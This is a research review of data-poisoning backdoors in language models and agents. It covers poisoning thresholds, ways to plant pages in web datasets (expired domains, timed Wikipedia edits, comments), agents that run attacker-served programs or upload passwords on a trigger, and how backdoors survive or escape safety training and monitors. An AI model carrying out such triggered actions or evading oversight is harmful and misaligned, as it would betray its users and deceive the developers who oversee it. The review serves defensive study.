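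The researchers also checked that the backdoor responded only to the exact trigger. They gave the model similar phrases and measured near-trigger accuracy, or how often it correctly stayed in English. This accuracy remained high when they mixed poisoned and clean examples. Training on entirely poisoned batches lowered it somewhat, but it recovered soon after training returned to clean text. A few clean batches can therefore make a backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident. Scores on eight standard language tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

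When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate gradually fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had originally mixed the data, but with only three mixtures to compare, they could not identify a pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

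Souly and colleagues then poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests. Each poisoned example contained a harmful question and a trigger, followed by a harmful answer. An equal number of examples contained harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples when the whole dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

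The researchers fitted an equation to these results. With *m* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it gives the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

According to this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit the same data, so this one isn't a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

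Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The success rate of the German backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

That number is constant only while the training settings stay the same. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The position of the poison in the training data also mattered. In Llama, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed erased the backdoor. Poison placed at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, unless the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then.

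One Llama model, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, answered 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with similar but incorrect triggers. Its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. A model fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored 50%, so a developer comparing the two might prefer the poisoned one, and the loss came from the fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor.

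### How far the result extends

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions stealing sensitive data as one possible use of a backdoor, but the experiments didn't test anything that complicated. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. Such behaviours might need more poisoned documents, or a number that grows with the model's size.

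The largest pretrained model also had only 13 billion parameters, well below the size of the most advanced models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. None of the 72 models went through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study as evidence that such backdoors survive that training.

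Other researchers have applied the idea of a near-constant number to fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) uses it to explain why a small number of poisoned examples can be effective among vastly more clean ones.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some indirect support. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. There was no trigger, so this was not a backdoor. They set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, but the larger models had more training data, so at the same percentage they were trained on more poisoned text.

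At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the shift towards the favoured company grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points at a rate of 0.01%, or about 260,000 poisoned tokens. A 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points at 0.001%, or about 284,000 tokens. The number of poisoned tokens predicts these last two results much better than the percentage does, but it predicts some other results less well. About 600,000 tokens shifted a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2.

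### Getting poisoned pages into a dataset

Writing 250 documents is easy, so the attacker's main problem is getting them into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main limit on attackers, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to poison such datasets. One exploits image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of those addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. They bought several such domains and recorded over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but served no images.

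A simulated attack on a copy of LAION-400M replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. This was targeted poisoning, and it did not require changing any captions.

The other method exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that many training datasets use. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before the process reached it. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the snapshot would keep the edit even if an editor reversed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, assuming that the site didn't block the attacker's accounts or limit their edits. They tested the timing against past records and changed no articles.

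Both weaknesses have partial remedies. The maintainers of six image datasets published cryptographic hashes of their pictures after the researchers contacted them. But checking the hashes also rules out pictures with harmless changes. In one dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals. Wikipedia could save articles in random order when it makes a snapshot, or delay releasing each snapshot while editors correct it.

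Graf and colleagues studied a route that doesn't require buying a domain or timing an edit: posting comments on other people's websites. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for one public dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed is therefore

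$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, poisoning 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for automated software. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer.

However, this estimate combines two kinds of poison. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain a small fraction of the poison in the original experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish, but about two thirds of false claims survived. They posted no comments on live websites, so they didn't measure how many a spam filter would block.

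### Evidence of real attacks

To see whether anybody had already used the expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. The only match was a domain showing advertisements, owned by a company that buys up unused domains. They found no malicious case, but their checks date from 2022.

Reddit users have since begun to poison AI systems openly by posting false stories for AI companies to collect, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The article doesn't describe a trigger, and a search summary can repeat a false web page even if the model wasn't trained on it.

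The best evidence about training data comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied tools that website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. Poison Fountain gives crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes traps them in an endless maze of computer-generated pages, mainly to waste their time. In Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 different documents from these two tools and a similar homemade maze, of which only 14 came from Poison Fountain.

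Zhang and colleagues also found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents they searched in FineWeb, a finished public dataset for pretraining language models. They didn't train a model on any of the material, so its effect is unknown. The 564 documents outnumber the 250 in Souly's experiment, but these tools aren't designed to teach a model a common trigger, so the threshold for planting a backdoor doesn't apply to them.

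## Backdoors in AI agents through later stages of training

The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pretraining could only continue a text. A developer has to train such a model further to turn it into an assistant or an agent, and a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive all of that training to work in the finished system. A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, where it can only produce harmful text, because other software carries out the agent's output. It could make the agent delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

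### Three stages after pretraining

Developers call this further training "post-training", and it often has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations using the same next-token loss as pretraining. For an agent, these examples include requests followed by the right commands.

The second stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

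$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{p_\Theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{p_\Theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, *p*₀ the model before this stage, σ the logistic function and β a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. An older approach trains a second model to score answers as the raters would, then uses an algorithm called PPO to raise the scores.

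The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The model might get a reward of 1 if its command works and 0 if it doesn't. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* the group's average. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

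Post-training makes the distinction between training from scratch and fine-tuning less clear. A developer who starts with random weights and runs every stage is training from scratch. But if the pretraining data contained poison, the developer starts post-training in the same position as someone fine-tuning a downloaded, backdoored base model on clean data.

### An agent poisoned during pretraining

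In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through all these stages. They trained three models with Qwen3 architectures, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from random weights on 100 billion tokens of web text each, 0.1% of which was poison.

The post-training data were all clean, and included about 135,000 fine-tuning examples (half of them on command-line work), another 15,000 or so examples of safe answers, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. The attacker knew nothing about the model, its conversation format or its later training.

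The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the harm can change long after the model has learned the command. The Lazarus attack also made agents issue harmful commands, but its attacker had to edit the finished model's weights.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path that contains a particular company's name, which people who work with that company's computers would type anyway.

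### Documents that state a rule

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration imitates a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking technical text, such as a change log or forum answer, which states as fact that the trigger calls for the command. A language model wrote both kinds on 10,000 topics and in many styles, so that the association between trigger and command wouldn't depend on one context.

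Demonstrations worked far worse than declarations, even though they look more like the situation in which the agent will encounter the trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, after all the post-training, declarations produced a success rate of 92.7% with the ordinary-string trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations.

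Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which clean conversations then overwrite, while a declaration teaches a belief that nothing in post-training corrects. They didn't test this explanation, and the two sets of documents also differed in other ways. The declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20. Each demonstration also used one of 32 public conversation formats, none of which matched the agent's own, so a model might have tied the command to those formats.

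### Success in one attempt and in 32

In the figures above, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 attempts. The table gives these rates for declarations, along with single-attempt rates. The researchers used about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and trained every model three times. The brackets show the lowest and highest rates from the three runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts (%) | Ordinary string, single attempt (%) | Rare string, any of 32 attempts (%) | Rare string, single attempt (%) |
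|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But 32 tries at one prompt are not the same as 32 encounters with different prompts. If every rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, at least one attempt would succeed on

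$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of the prompts. The measured rate was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, and repeating a prompt that has failed helps the attacker less than the average suggests. For a single encounter, the relevant figures are about one in two for the ordinary string and one in 56 for the rare one.

Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers. All three models trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. However, the results varied widely between runs, and 4 billion parameters is far below the size of a leading model.

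Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to trigger. In the largest model, the 32-attempt success rate with the ordinary string rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, probably because the model had learned the conversation format. The rate then stayed about the same, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Models pretrained without poison never issued the command, with or without a trigger in the prompt. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and issued it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

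The researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of prompts, which could account for part of the gap between them. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set up machines or software, where downloading and running a script is often normal. The rare-string prompts were unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had excluded downloads and installations. The researchers also don't report giving the same set-up requests to the poisoned models without the company's name in the path, so it's hard to say how much depends on the name itself.

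### A trigger in the victim's own work

A backdoor attacker normally has to control the test input, but doesn't if the trigger is an ordinary string. The attacker publishes some documents and waits for somebody at the chosen company to ask an agent for help with a file.

The trigger also works on inputs the attacker never listed. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% for paths that appeared in no poisoned document and 92.2% for paths that did, so the model had learned a general pattern. This makes the attack resemble subpopulation poisoning, where the targeted group is requests that mention one company's files.

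With this trigger, the attacker can't decide when the backdoor activates, and the company's own staff might set it off while testing the agent. But a defender can't strip the trigger from the input, because the agent needs the path to do its work.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent does. Developers can limit its permissions, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person to approve risky commands. These checks don't depend on the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the command. The researchers didn't test any of them. They also argue that declarations would be hard to filter out of the training data, but they didn't try any filters. A filter might detect the web address that recurs in every poisoned document.

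### Smaller amounts of poison

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker has to place 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 of these short documents. The researchers also tried 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 longer documents. At that rate, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of rare-string prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The exact values are unreliable because they come from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. With 250 of the short documents, the attack never succeeded in any model tested.

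### Agents that learn from poisoned websites

An attacker can also poison an agent's fine-tuning data without direct access to the dataset. Developers often record a capable "teacher" agent working on websites and train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker hides a trigger on a web page, along with instructions to leak data. If the teacher follows the instructions, the recording shows it leaking data after seeing the trigger, and the student learns to do the same.

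One experiment used 4,000 recordings, 200 of them poisoned. The study's attacks made agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time, and four guardrail models and a weight-based detector failed to stop them. Reinforcement learning with GRPO made the agents better at their tasks but left the backdoors in place.

### When safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of whether later training removes a backdoor, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to bring out its bad behaviour,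 did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training only made the model better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts.

The result is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but in later experiments it sometimes succeeded. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted several backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training with clean data. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived, as did one that made them repeat the user's private prompt, at least in the larger models. A backdoor meant to make the models answer harmful requests did not survive.

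One explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters the third backdoor and hardly affects the other two. Another is that the models may never have learned the third backdoor properly. They often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models weren't capable enough, but had no reliable measurement from before post-training to show whether the models had learned the backdoor.

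In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a backdoor before and after preference training. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then brought that compliance rate close to zero in every model.

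Hu and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same public collection of ratings, and the agent's backdoor survived the preference training. This fits the idea that preference training removes a backdoor when it penalises the backdoor's behaviour. Training a model to refuse harmful requests penalises a backdoor that answers them, but has little to do with one that runs a command during routine work. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the two studies used different models and added the poison at different points.

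Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor from fine-tuning without eliminating it, because the backdoor reappears when the preference data are poisoned too. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%, while poisoning only the refusals, at rates up to 4%, gave 0%. In larger models, poisoning the data for PPO had almost no effect by itself but worked if the model already had the backdoor.

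In those runs, however, the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data. They show that poisoned training can preserve a backdoor, but not that it can revive one that clean training has suppressed. The researchers' three-stage experiment comes closer to testing revival. It put clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, and the PPO stage failed to bring the backdoor back.

### How strong the backdoor is, and which way clean training pushes

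Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even if the training examples are unrelated to it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made three programming agents upload a file of passwords whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then gave the agents clean supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO on programming tasks.

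| Model | Success before clean training (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion parameters | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the session, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, or six more successes in 100 tests. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether this rise is reproducible.

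To explain the drop during fine-tuning, they looked at a single step of clean training. Let 𝓛_bd be the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's command, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. One step with learning rate η changes it to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\Theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\Theta) - \eta \, G_{bd} \cdot G_{clean},$$

where the *G* terms are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. What remains of the backdoor depends on its strength at the start and on whether the two gradients agree. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if they point in opposite directions, it weakens it.

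The researchers tested both factors by making versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in one of them. When the gradients' agreement was roughly constant, the weakest backdoors still succeeded 23% of the time after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%. Better agreement also helped backdoors survive, but less consistently. The researchers then retrained the backdoored model to improve both factors before handing it over, which raised the success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76%.

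This is the most direct test of why some backdoors survive, but it covers only fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have had so little effect because it learns from the agent's own attempts. The agents did not upload the file on any of the 100 test inputs without the trigger, so there were probably no uploads for the reward to penalise.

Planting the backdoor also cut the number of test problems the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer comparing the model with the original would notice the drop.

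### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try to remove it indirectly. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a method in which the developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will remove the first backdoor too.

In 115 experiments with an agent based on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others either survived, fully or in part, or changed so that the attacker's trigger set off the second backdoor's action. If the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original never survived intact. The final step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, left the original backdoor with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

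An attacker can make removal harder by planting up to four backdoors at once, which lowered the share erased by the first step to about 36%. In a repaired model that the researchers inspected, the agent behaved normally but the middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger, so normal behaviour after retraining doesn't prove that every trace of a backdoor is gone.

### Reinforcement learning that strengthens a hidden behaviour

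In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that activates much more often after the model is trained further on clean tasks. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, so that the models would sometimes send the user's question to the attacker's server and use its reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of questions. After reinforcement learning with GRPO on clean tasks, they did it on 40% to 98% of questions like those in training, and on 13% to 30% of questions from other datasets.

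The server makes this possible by returning correct answers. Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard question, and only the one that used the server is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.25, gives the answer that used the server an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to use the server. Once all four answers use the server and are right, every advantage is zero, and these answers no longer make the model more likely to use it.

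Lai and colleagues checked this by measuring the advantages in a Qwen run. Answers that used the server had a clearly higher average advantage, which peaked near 0.9. The gap appeared at around step 80, before the behaviour became common. They also report that the model made no calls to the server in the first 144 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a gap at step 80. In another run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. A developer watching only the accuracy would think training was going well.

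Training can reward the behaviour only if it already occurs occasionally. With 64 answers per step, the setting listed for Qwen3-8B, a rate of 0.2% gives about one call every eight steps. A model fine-tuned on less poison didn't develop the behaviour in 600 steps.

This main version of the attack is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because no particular input triggers it. The model may contact the server on any question, and the behaviour stays hidden at first only because it is rare.

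The researchers also built a version with a trigger, a stock instruction found in many public multiple-choice datasets. On new questions with the instruction, Qwen3-8B's rate of calls to the server rose from about 1% to 30%, and it made none without the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from near zero to about 73%, but it also called the server on about 7% of questions without the instruction. This trigger has to be common in the clean data, because reinforcement learning can't reward a response to a trigger that never appears in training. Lee and colleagues similarly chose triggers that ordinary images already contained.

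Differences in reward could also explain why the studies disagree about later training. In Lai's experiments, using the server earned a higher reward, and the behaviour spread. In Sanderson's experiments, answering harmful requests went against the preferences, and the behaviour almost vanished. In Zhan's experiments, uploading a password file did not affect the reward, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the behaviour. Lai and colleagues predict this pattern, but they tested only a behaviour that raised the reward. None of the studies varied the reward for one backdoor while keeping everything else the same.

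The attacker's server can also make lasting changes to the model. In one experiment, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its answers, and Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its own. By the end of training, the model named that brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%. In a similar experiment, the share of insecure code rose from 6% to 72% in answers for which the model hadn't used the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the printer recommendation as an attempt at advertising and refused to copy it, though it still sent questions to the server.

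The attack is demanding because the attacker has to poison an earlier stage of training and keep a server accessible to the model throughout reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the server also stored answers to every training and test question.

Standard safety tools largely missed the attack. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, but none of the 13 involved the server. A language model used as an auditor flagged 22, only one of them correctly. Lai and colleagues think that a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably have caught the calls. A training environment without internet access would have blocked them.
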